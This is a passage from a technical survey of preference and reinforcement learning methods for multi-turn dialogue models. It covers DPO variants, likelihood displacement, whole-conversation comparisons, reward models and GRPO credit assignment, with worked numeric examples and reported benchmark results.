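- **Misunderstanding:** ChatGPT deliberately picked something irrelevant from the history and treated it as what the user meant.

The model's scores rose mainly after the first turn:

| Benchmark and turns | Before preference training | After |
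|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, turn 1 | 7.15 | 7.18 |
| MT-Bench, turn 2 | 6.46 | 6.90 |
| MT-Bench++, turns 3–5 | 6.51 | 7.06 |
| MT-Bench++, turns 6–8 | 6.63 | 6.72 |

We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to use the history better, although the gain had nearly disappeared by the last three turns. The hallucination pairs alone raised the overall MT-Bench score from 6.81 to 7.06, slightly more than all three kinds of pairs did together. The combination scored highest on MT-Bench++, at 6.85, but it probably also contained more pairs than any single kind.

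Parrot's rejected replies ignore or misread what came before. In a sharded conversation, the model often has the opposite problem of relying too much on its own earlier answer. Sun and colleagues didn't test for this problem. They also didn't compare their pairs with ordinary preference pairs, so some of the improvement could come from preference training in general.

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (*TurnWise*, 2026) make a similar comparison on a different dataset. They trained Olmo 3 7B on its usual preference data, with or without extra multi-turn pairs. They built each conversation from an existing single-turn request by having GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions, which they placed before the request as earlier user messages. In their benchmark, a judge compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request sent on its own. A win rate below 50%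 means that the conversation made the replies worse.

Adding 20,000 conversations to the usual data raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2%. Scores on single-turn tests of instruction-following and knowledge hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 such conversations raised the win rate more, from 30.1% to 42.9%, but the instruction-following score fell from 81.3 to 76.7 and the knowledge score from 66.7 to 61.4. Graf and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning depends more on the absolute quality of the replies, whereas preference training needs only one reply to be better than the other.

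Every user message in this benchmark is complete in itself, and a strong model wrote the earlier replies. The improvement therefore shows that multi-turn pairs can make a model more robust to a long history, but not that it can combine facts from several messages or recover from its own mistakes.

### Asking versus answering

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs around whether to answer or ask for missing information, the decision that matters most early in a sharded conversation. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from conversations in which each assistant reply either asks a clarifying question or answers. The existing reply is the chosen one, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that does the opposite.

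ACT then updates the pairs during training. For each history, the current model writes a reply, and a classifier labels it as asking a clarifying question or answering. If the model made the wrong choice, its reply becomes the rejected reply. If it made the right choice, a simulated user responds to any clarifying questions until the model gives an answer. If that answer is good enough, the model's text becomes the chosen side of the pair; otherwise, it becomes the rejected side. The model trains on the updated pair with the ordinary DPO loss. A simulated continuation can run over several turns, so some of these pairs fall outside the single-turn case for which DPO was derived.

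In one test example, the user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered $909, the 2019 figure. After training with ACT, it asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and correctly answered $1,305.

The researchers trained Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on small sets of conversations from three tasks. PACIFIC has questions about financial tables and text, Abg-CoQA has questions about a passage, and AmbigSQL has requests for database queries. For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO on replies by Gemini Ultra and the smaller Gemini Pro, always treating Ultra's reply as the preferred one, whether it asked a question or gave an answer.

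| Measure | Training conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC: asking or answering | 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| PACIFIC: asking or answering | 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| PACIFIC: answers after asking | 50 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 57.2 |
| PACIFIC: answers after asking | 250 | 56.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 |
| Abg-CoQA: asking or answering | 50 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
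| Abg-CoQA: asking or answering | 250 | 45.1 | 46.8 | 53.3 |
| AmbigSQL: correct queries | 50 | 21.9 | 35.9 | 43.6 |
| AmbigSQL: correct queries | 250 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 52.3 |

The score for choosing between asking and answering averages a separate score for each action, so a model can't do well by always answering. On Abg-CoQA, ordinary DPO with 250 conversations made the right choice 88.0% of the time, but its averaged score was only 46.8. A model that never asked anything would get the same figures if 88% of the questions needed a direct answer. ACT scored 53.3, which is not much better, so it seems to have learned little about when to ask on this task, although its final answers did improve.

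ACT's advantage is largest when data is scarce. On AmbigSQL, its lead over supervised fine-tuning shrank from 21.7 points with 50 conversations to 1.3 with 250. Supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1, higher than any ACT run, but no ACT run used that much data.

### What a fixed pair leaves out

Much of ACT's success came from sampling and simulation. With 50 PACIFIC conversations, ordinary DPO on the fixed asking-and-answering pairs scored 74.8 for choosing whether to ask or answer, compared with 69.0 for supervised fine-tuning. But it scored slightly lower on answers after a clarifying question, at 40.5 compared with 43.5. When Chen, Sun and colleagues added replies sampled from the current model, the two scores rose to 81.4 and 50.1. Also simulating the rest of the conversation raised the first score only slightly, to 82.2, but raised the second to 57.2.

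The single-turn DPO loss compares a fixed pair of replies and uses no information about later turns. Training can therefore favour a clarifying question even if the model then misuses the user's answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) measures asking and answering separately and concludes that answering well after clarification remains the bottleneck. One remedy is to choose the preferred reply based on later turns. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a DPO method that simulates the user's responses to several possible questions and scores each question by the accuracy of the final answer.

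The conversation history is also fixed. ACT samples the reply from the current model, but the messages before it still come from the dataset. Like supervised fine-tuning, DPO therefore gives a model little training on its own earlier mistakes unless the developer collects histories that contain them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) warns that pairing a model's own replies directly with reference answers could make the model less fluent, because the reference answers may be wordy and improbable for it. Training on pairs also does not always work better than training on good examples alone. In *TO-GATE* (2025), a study of questions that draw out a user's preferences, ordinary DPO tended to do worse than a supervised method that used only successful conversations.

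### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked example, the log-probability of the chosen reply rose by 2 nats and that of the rejected reply fell by 3. If they had instead fallen by 2 and 7 nats, the difference would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474. But the model would be about seven times less likely to write the chosen reply than it was before training. The lost probability has to go to other replies, which may be better or worse.

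Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen even with one prompt and one-word replies. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

Their explanation starts from how a language model scores each possible next token, which is by comparing an internal vector with a vector for that token. DPO pushes the internal vector towards the chosen token and away from the rejected one. If the two tokens have similar vectors, these pushes largely cancel, and the remaining push may raise the scores of quite different tokens. For longer replies, the researchers add up the model's internal vectors over each reply. Their similarity score is the dot product of the two sums minus the squared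 length of the chosen reply's sum. When they trained on groups of pairs with different scores, the chosen replies lost more probability in the higher-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, which had been proposed earlier as an explanation, did not predict the losses.

Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, applying DPO to pairs of replies the model had written itself. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. After training, the share of requests the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Sampling from the current model, as ACT does, therefore doesn't prevent displacement if the two replies are too similar. The researchers also note that displacement is probably harmless in much general training, since the probability may move to equally good wordings.

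*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related problem, the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely reply raises the probability of the model's most likely output and lowers that of nearly everything else. In dialogue, this could make artificial rejected replies counterproductive. If the model would never have written the flawed reply and its most likely response is still $96, training against the flawed reply might make $96 even more likely.

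### Proposed remedies

Several remedies change the loss. One adds the supervised loss on the chosen reply. Another, DPO-Positive, penalises the model only when the chosen reply becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, by subtracting λ times the drop in log-probability from the difference between the log-ratios. In the example where both replies fall, the chosen reply drops by 2 nats, so a λ of 5 changes the difference from 5 nats to 5 − 5 × 2 = −5. The loss becomes 0.974, which is higher than at the start. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a released model trained with DPO-Positive.

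In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) find that, at common settings, the added supervised loss pushes on the chosen reply at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the method turns largely into supervised fine-tuning. They also find that DPO-Positive still allows training to bring the loss towards its minimum by pushing the rejected reply's probability towards zero. Their version, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected reply's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, so the model eventually has to raise the chosen reply's probability to lower the loss further. They prove that, with an equal mixture and a single pair, the chosen reply always keeps at least half its original probability, provided that every training step lowers the loss.

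On an instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.7 after ordinary DPO, 72.5 after DPO-Positive, 73.5 with the added supervised loss and 74.3 after Bounded-DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences this small may be partly due to chance. Their tests used single requests rather than conversations.

Razin and colleagues instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding the supervised loss did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes introducing them through a curriculum that orders training examples by difficulty.

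The disagreement matters for dialogue, where a good reply and a bad one can be nearly identical. Two solutions to Mia's problem may share most of their working and differ only in whether they subtract the 12 free rolls. A filter might remove this pair, even though the pair isolates the mistake the model needs to unlearn. Pairs that contrast a question with an answer differ more obviously and are probably safer, but they can't teach a model how to revise its working once the user supplies the missing fact.

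## Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

The value of a clarifying question often becomes clear only a few messages later, when the model uses the answer. Comparing single replies misses this, so several research groups have trained models on pairs of whole conversations. In Mia's case, the model in the chosen conversation might ask how many rolls she sells and arrive at $72, while in the rejected one it guesses $96 and never corrects itself. A verifier can label such pairs automatically, but the single-turn DPO loss relies on both replies answering the same history, and two conversations have different histories as soon as the model's first replies differ.

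### Two turns, two histories

Suppose the user gives the trays and the price in the first message and mentions the 12 free rolls in the second. In conversation A, the model asks how many rolls Mia sells and then answers $72. In conversation B, it guesses $96 and then repeats that figure. Both start from the same history, h₁, but the second replies answer different histories. If we apply DPO's formula for the reward separately at each turn, each conversation's total contains

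β × log Z(h₁) + β × log Z(h₂)

Subtracting one total from the other removes Z(h₁), which the conversations share. It doesn't remove Z(h₂), which has a different value in each.

For example, suppose β = 1 and the reward is 1 for a conversation that ends with $72 and 0 otherwise. If the reference model would reach $72 with probability 0.8 after asking, Z(h₂) is 0.8 × e + 0.2 ≈ 2.37. If it would reach $72 with probability 0.3 after guessing, Z(h₂) is 0.3 × e + 0.7 ≈ 1.52. The normalising term is larger when the reference model is more likely to succeed, so its logarithm measures how promising the conversation is at that point.

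Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, use this fact to remove the term. They work backwards from the last turn and count the promise of the second history as part of the value of the first reply. If the first reply fully determines what the user writes next, the best policy π* satisfies

β × log [π*(y₁ | h₁) / π_ref(y₁ | h₁)] = β × log Z(h₂) − β × log Z(h₁)

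β × log [π*(y₂ | h₂) / π_ref(y₂ | h₂)] = reward − β × log Z(h₂)

Adding the two lines eliminates Z(h₂). If the reference model asks with probability 0.1 and guesses with probability 0.9, the log-ratios are:

| | A: asks, then $72 | B: guesses, then $96 again |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.394 | −0.055 |
| Second reply | 0.135 | −0.416 |
| Sum | 0.529 | −0.471 |

The sums differ by exactly 1, the difference in reward. We can therefore compare whole conversations by adding up the log-ratios of the model's replies, provided the other party is predictable.

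Users can answer the same question in different ways. When the model asks how many rolls Mia sells, the user might mention the 12 free rolls or just write "most of them". Suppose the two answers are equally likely, and the reference model reaches $72 with probability only 0.1 after the vague one. The logarithm of Z(h₂) is then 0.86 after the helpful answer and 0.16 after the vague one, with an average of 0.51. The value of asking depends on this average, but each recorded conversation contains only one of the two answers. The sum of log-ratios is off by 0.35 in one direction or the other, so training rewards or penalizes the model for the user's choice of words. Xiong and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the randomness of the other party's messages, and conclude that the loss is biased for chat.

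### Multi-turn DPO and predictable partners

The multi-turn DPO loss replaces each of the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss with a sum over all the model's replies in that conversation. Like supervised fine-tuning, it masks the tokens that the model did not write. The probability of the other party's response to a given history does not depend on the policy being trained, so it cancels out of the true ratio.

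Xiong and colleagues tested the loss on models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code. A code interpreter takes the user's place, and the bias disappears because the same code normally produces the same output. They sampled 30 attempts at each problem, paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, trained on the pairs and repeated the process for three rounds. For comparison, they ran DPO in rounds without masking the interpreter's output. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and then on the harder MATH set.

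| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO without masking | Multi-turn DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking added between 1.1 and 2.5 points. The researchers normally replaced the reference model after each round with the newly trained one, and this mattered more than masking for Gemma 1.1, the model on which they tested it. When they kept the original reference model throughout, multi-turn DPO reached only 79.9 and 48.0, below the version without masking.

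For conversations with people, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to predict how well a conversation will turn out from its history so far, then using its predictions to correct the loss for chance variation in the user's replies. They left this to future work, and adding the second network would remove much of DPO's simplicity.

### DMPO and a single normalising constant

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change what the policy has to stay close to. Ordinary DPO penalises a policy for departing from the reference model's replies to a given history. Their method, DMPO, penalises it for changing how often each combination of history and reply occurs over a whole conversation. This frequency is called the occupancy measure, and it counts each turn less than the one before by a discount factor γ between 0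 and 1. The best occupancy measure d* has the form

d*(h, y) = d_ref(h, y) × exp(r(h, y) / β) / Z

Because d* is one distribution over all combinations, it has the same constant Z for every history. But the constant appears once per turn, so it would not cancel when a five-turn conversation is compared with a three-turn one. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's total reward by the sum of its discounts, which makes the constants cancel.

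In the resulting loss, each reply's log-ratio has a weight. For reply number t in a conversation of T replies, counting from zero, the weight is

φ(t, T) = γᵗ × (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

With γ = 0.9, four replies have weights of 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. Even if γ is close to 1, the last of the four counts only a quarter as much as the first. This suits a model that needs to stop guessing early, but it puts little weight on the final reply, where the model has to revise its working.

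The derivation has gaps. A history contains all the earlier replies, so a policy can't set the frequencies independently, and the ideal occupancy measure may be unattainable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their loss a good approximation. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) add that the derivation applies the discount twice and divides by length without proof that this is valid.

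Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on agents in a simulated online shop, a text-based science laboratory and a simulated household, not on dialogue. They used expert attempts as the chosen examples and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. Many of the model's attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. When the training data included these attempts, DMPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest difference, 0.041, favoured DPO.

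When the worst attempts were removed, DMPO's closest competitor was ETO, an earlier method that simply adds up the log-ratios as multi-turn DPO does. In the shop, DMPO scored 0.701, ETO 0.698 and supervised fine-tuning 0.631. In the laboratory, DMPO scored 0.724 to ETO's 0.685 on familiar kinds of task, but its lead shrank to 0.617 against 0.611 on unfamiliar ones. DMPO is still used for agents, and *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies it to models that work at a command line.

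Ma and colleagues compared several kinds of preference training using SOTOPIA, a dialogue benchmark in which two characters with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete. Before the preference training, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations generated by GPT-4-turbo. The scores, from 0 to 10, measure how far the model's character achieved its goal.

| Training | Talking to a copy of itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
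|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| Single-turn DPO | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 |

ETO and DMPO used the same pairs of conversations, so DMPO's weights and length correction made no difference here. Both beat single-turn DPO, although its pairs came from a different sampling procedure.

Ma and colleagues propose SDPO, which compares segments of conversations. They point out that a failed conversation can contain many good replies, and training on comparisons of whole conversations makes all of them less likely. If a user asks for help, gets a sensible question and then receives a wrong answer, training penalises the question too. SDPO uses GPT-4o to find the reply that went wrong, then samples five new continuations from just before it and keeps the best. GPT-4o then picks the part of the new continuation that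 made the difference, usually three turns, and SDPO compares it with an equally long part of the original.

Using segments of equal length is meant to make DMPO's constant cancel without any correction. But Ma and colleagues' published loss weights every reply equally, which does not follow from the occupancy measure. Under that measure, earlier replies should count more because every later history includes them. The published loss is multi-turn DPO applied to a segment, and it has the same bias when the partner is unpredictable.

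Matching the lengths seems to matter in practice. When the rejected segment had three turns and the chosen one had one, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. The same happened with five rejected turns and three chosen ones. When the chosen segment was longer, scores fell but training did not collapse. An uncancelled constant alone doesn't obviously explain why it matters which segment is longer. The collapse may come partly from lowering the probability of many replies while raising that of only a few.

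### MTPO and judgments of complete conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO's direct loss. Its method, MTPO, estimates the average outcome of a reply from sampled conversations, so it does not need the normalising terms to cancel or the user to be predictable. The only feedback it needs is a judgment of which of two complete conversations with the same opening is better.

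Some researchers argue that a judge who sees only one turn can't tell whether asking a clarifying question was better than answering, because that depends on what the user and the model write next.

MTPO also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption that every conversation has a score that explains people's choices. A group of judges might prefer conversation A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores fits that pattern. The aim is instead a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the comparison includes a penalty for straying from the reference model. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium. Each update makes the new probability of a reply proportional to

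π_ref(y | h)^(αη) × π_old(y | h)^(1 − αη) × exp(η × Q(h, y))

Here π_old is the policy before the update, η is the step size and α is the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Q is the probability that a conversation continuing from reply y beats a separate conversation generated by the current policy, minus the expected penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium. After t updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most a constant divided by t + 1. The proof assumes that Q is known exactly and that the probabilities for each history can be set independently. Neither condition holds for the language model they trained, because it uses the same weights for all histories and a second network estimates Q. Their training also omits one of the terms that keep updates small. The proof therefore supports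 the idea behind MTPO but does not guarantee that the trained model converges.

The main test was a simulated lesson in which one small T5 model played a teacher and another played a student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra judged the conversations. A variant of MTPO that mixes the current policy with the reference model performed best. The table shows how often each method on the left beat the one beside it.

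| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO variant against supervised fine-tuning | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO variant against a reward model trained on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| Reward model trained on whole conversations against one trained on single turns | 54.8% | 82.0% |

The last row is the most direct test of whole-conversation feedback, because both methods use reinforcement learning with a reward model. The advantage was small for the smaller teacher and large for the bigger one. Shani and colleagues also tried judging individual replies by simulating the rest of the conversation after each one. With a smaller model as judge, the resulting teacher lost to the one trained on whole conversations 59% of the time. They suggest that estimates of a reply's future value become outdated as the policy changes during training.

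In a second test, a model tried to sell a car for as much as possible. MTPO learned only from comparisons of conversations and reached an average reward of 58.6, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the price itself (58.4). Using a reward model trained on the same comparisons gave 53.2. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) extends another algorithm to this setting in theory, but its experiments cover only single turns.

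### REFUEL and continuations of a shared history

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the normalising problem by pairing replies to the same history. In its method, REFUEL, the current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The model then writes two replies to the history h, and the conversation continues separately from each until it ends. A reward model scores both finished conversations. Because both replies follow h, their normalising terms are equal, as in single-turn DPO.

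REFUEL then adjusts the new policy π to minimise

( (1/η) × [log (π(y | h) / π_old(y | h)) − log (π(y′ | h) / π_old(y′ | h))] − [r − r′] )²

where y and y′ are the two replies, r and r′ are the rewards of the finished conversations, and a larger η allows bigger changes. The squared error also deals with the user's randomness. If Mia's problem ends correctly 80% of the time after a question and 30% of the time after a guess, a single pair of conversations might give a difference of 1, 0 or −1. The value that minimises the average squared error is the mean, 0.5. With η = 1, training would raise the odds of asking rather than guessing by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The next round then samples new conversations from the updated model.

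Gao and colleagues prove that one of the policies produced during training performs nearly as well as any policy whose conversations the training data covers. For a given regression error, the shortfall grows linearly with the number of turns, whereas in imitation learning it grows quadratically in the worst case. The theorem requires the regression to be accurate on average, and it doesn't guarantee the best possible policy because REFUEL can't learn from replies it never samples.

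The REFUEL researchers trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 compared the results with conversations by the original model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. REBEL, an earlier single-turn method by some of the same researchers, uses the same squared error, so comparing REFUEL with REBEL's variants shows which parts of REFUEL help.

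| Source of the history | Reply that training improves | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Current model | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Dataset | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current model (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Using the model's own histories and training on outcomes after any reply each added about 2.7 points to the average win rate, and together they added about 5. By the fifth turn, using the model's own histories made more difference, which is consistent with the objection to off-policy training. Each win rate comes from 500 conversations, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. In the last two turns, REFUEL's model also beat the untrained model more often than Llama-3.1-70B did, although Llama-3.1-70B had a higher average, at 61.2%.

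In another test, the user's messages came from a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the best REBEL variant won 80.2%. The messages were fixed in advance, however, so they did not depend on what the model wrote.

In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) also branch from a shared history but train with ordinary DPO. At each turn, the model writes several possible replies, a simulation continues the conversation for a few messages after each one, and a judge scores the resulting branches. The replies whose branches score highest and lowest become a preference pair if the scores differ by at least 0.1, and the conversation continues from the best reply.

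They applied this to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change a habit. Llama-2-7B played the counsellor, and GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who smoked or were obese. The researchers compared judging each reply immediately with judging it after five further messages (three from the patient and two from the counsellor). Training ran for seven rounds. GPT-3.5 scored the test conversations using questionnaires about the patient's satisfaction and relationship with the counsellor.

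The untrained model's average score was 3.45. Without look-ahead, the score peaked at 3.78 after the fourth round and fell to 3.57 by the seventh. With look-ahead, it reached 3.98 in the seventh round. The difference between the two best models was not statistically significant for the overall score (p = 0.08), but it was for the relationship questionnaire (p = 0.03). Look-ahead scored higher in all seven rounds, which makes a real benefit more likely, but each round builds on the last, so the rounds are not independent evidence.

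This method makes less use of simulated continuations than REFUEL does. It records which reply won but not by how much. It also simulates only one continuation per reply, so an unusually cooperative patient can make an ordinary reply look like the best one.

### Scoring a whole conversation

In all of these dialogue experiments, either a language model played the other speaker or the messages were fixed in advance, so no real person responded to the trained models. Language models also judged most of the results. In the counselling study, GPT-3.5 played the patient and judged the conversations for both training and the final evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect what GPT-3.5 tends to rate highly. Baruch and colleagues report that its scores correlated only moderately with human assessments.

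A verifier avoids this problem for tasks such as Mia's, but it checks only the answer. It would give the same score to a conversation that reached $72 after a sensible question as to one that reached it after three wrong guesses. For open-ended conversations, developers need a reward model that can score the whole exchange.

*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary reward models are poorly prepared to compare whole conversations because of their training data. Most preference datasets contain single replies, or conversations that differ only in the last reply. When two conversations are identical up to the last reply, the reward model never has to distinguish a good earlier turn from a bad one, so it can do well in training without learning to detect that the assistant stopped following an instruction or contradicted itself several turns back.

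To fix this, they generate pairs that differ over several turns. They take the beginning of an existing conversation and have Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant, for up to five turns. In the rejected version, the assistant changes each user request into a related but different one and answers that instead. They then delete the altered requests, leaving fluent replies that do not quite answer the user.

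The researchers trained one reward model on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and another on those plus 31,000 of the new pairs. They then used each model to choose the best of two, four or eight chatbot replies at every turn of three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations produced with the second reward model, generally by a wider margin when there were more replies to choose from. Adding the new pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench, a mainly single-turn test of reward models, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

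This is weaker evidence about judging whole conversations than it appears. The same Gemini model wrote the new pairs and judged the results, and the second reward model was trained on a larger and more varied dataset. The artificial mistakes are also visible within a single turn, because each bad reply fails to answer the message before it. A reward model could learn to spot them without comparing distant parts of the conversation, and the improvement on a single-turn benchmark is consistent with that. A harder set of pairs would include replies that look fine on their own but conflict with something the user wrote earlier, such as an answer of $96 three messages after the user mentioned the free rolls. Li, Zhang and colleagues also used their reward model only to select replies, so whether it would improve a model trained with a method such as REFUEL is untested.

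## Reinforcement learning and credit for each turn

Comparing two conversations shows which one went better, but not which reply made the difference. This problem is worse in reinforcement learning, which often starts from a single score at the end of a conversation. Working out how much each reply contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment, and most research on multi-turn reinforcement learning is about it.

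### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a conversation as a decision process. The state is the history h that the model reads before it answers, and the action is its reply y. The transition adds y and the user's next message to h, forming the next history, h′. The reward usually comes only at the end of the conversation.

Three quantities describe how a conversation is going. V(h) is the average final reward from history h onwards if the model keeps to its current policy. Q(h, y) is the same average after the model has written reply y. The advantage is the difference between them:

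A(h, y) = Q(h, y) − V(h)

Suppose again that, before Mia's user mentions the free rolls, the model asks how many she sells with probability 0.1 and guesses $96 with probability 0.9. It reaches $72 in 80% of conversations after asking and in 30% after guessing. V(h) is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, so asking has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45 and guessing has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. If training could use these advantages, it would raise the probability of asking. In practice nobody knows their exact values, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate them.

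### Group relative policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, estimates V with a second network called a critic, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the critic. For each task, the policy writes a group of G rollouts, and rollout i receives the reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

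Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token that the model wrote in rollout i gets this same advantage. Training then maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ { min[ρᵢⱼ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ] − β × Dᵢⱼ }

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens the model generated in rollout i. The ratio ρᵢⱼ compares token j's probability under the current policy with its probability when the rollout was sampled. Clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good rollout has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further adds nothing to J, nor does lowering it further once a token in a bad rollout has become 20% less likely. The last term penalizes divergence from the reference model, as in the objective behind DPO, and Dᵢⱼ estimates the KL divergence. In a conversation, the sum skips the user's tokens, as in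 supervised fine-tuning.

Four conversations about Mia's rolls might receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, the single success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

If all four conversations succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate the probability of such a unanimous group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's success rate on the task and G is the group size. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight are unanimous. Over about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates, the share is 44%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. Another variant,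 Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation, which in GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks.

GRPO saves memory by not using a critic, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it often needs far more samples per prompt, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. That number is practical for single answers, but each sample of a five-turn conversation needs five replies from the model and up to five messages from a simulated user.

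### Fixed histories and fresh conversations

A developer can avoid much of this work by applying GRPO to a fixed history. The model reads a stored conversation and writes several versions of the last reply, and a verifier scores each one. All the replies answer the same history, so differences in reward reflect the replies, and no simulated user is needed. But this trains the model only on the last reply. If the assistant in the stored conversation has already guessed $96, training can teach the model to recover from the guess but not to avoid it.

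The alternative is to sample each conversation from scratch, with a simulated user responding to whatever the model writes. The model then has to continue from its own mistakes and can learn how an early reply affects a later one. But the rollouts in a group share only the user's opening message, which makes them harder to compare.

The value of fresh conversations also depends on how realistic the simulated user is. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy trained with an unrealistic simulated user can do well in simulation and poorly with people. They trained a simulated user for a mental-health chatbot by repeatedly teaching a second model to tell real conversations from simulated ones, then using DPO to make the simulated user harder to detect. This made its vocabulary more varied and its rate of exposing chatbot failures closer to that of real users. The warning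 is plausible, but it rests on argument, because the experiments cover testing chatbots rather than training them.

### Why one final reward teaches slowly

The four conversations about Mia's rolls might have gone like this:

| First reply | What followed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how many rolls she sells | Subtracts the 12 rolls and answers $72 | 1 | +1 |
| Guesses $96 | Repeats $96 | 0 | −1 |
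| Asks how many rolls she sells | Makes a slip in the arithmetic | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses $96 | Revises its answer to $72 | 1 | +1 |

Asking and guessing each get +1 once and −1 once, so the group gives no overall signal about the first reply, even though that reply matters most. Over many groups, asking earns a higher average reward because it succeeds more often. But if a model asks only 10% of the time, 66% of groups of four contain no question, and those groups provide no comparison between asking and guessing.

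As in comparisons of whole conversations, good replies are also penalized when a conversation fails. If a five-turn conversation fails solely because of a guess in the first turn, GRPO makes all five replies less likely, and later rollouts have to reverse the effect on the other four. These errors tend to average out, so the model can eventually learn the right behaviour from a final reward, but this takes many conversations, and more of them as conversations get longer.

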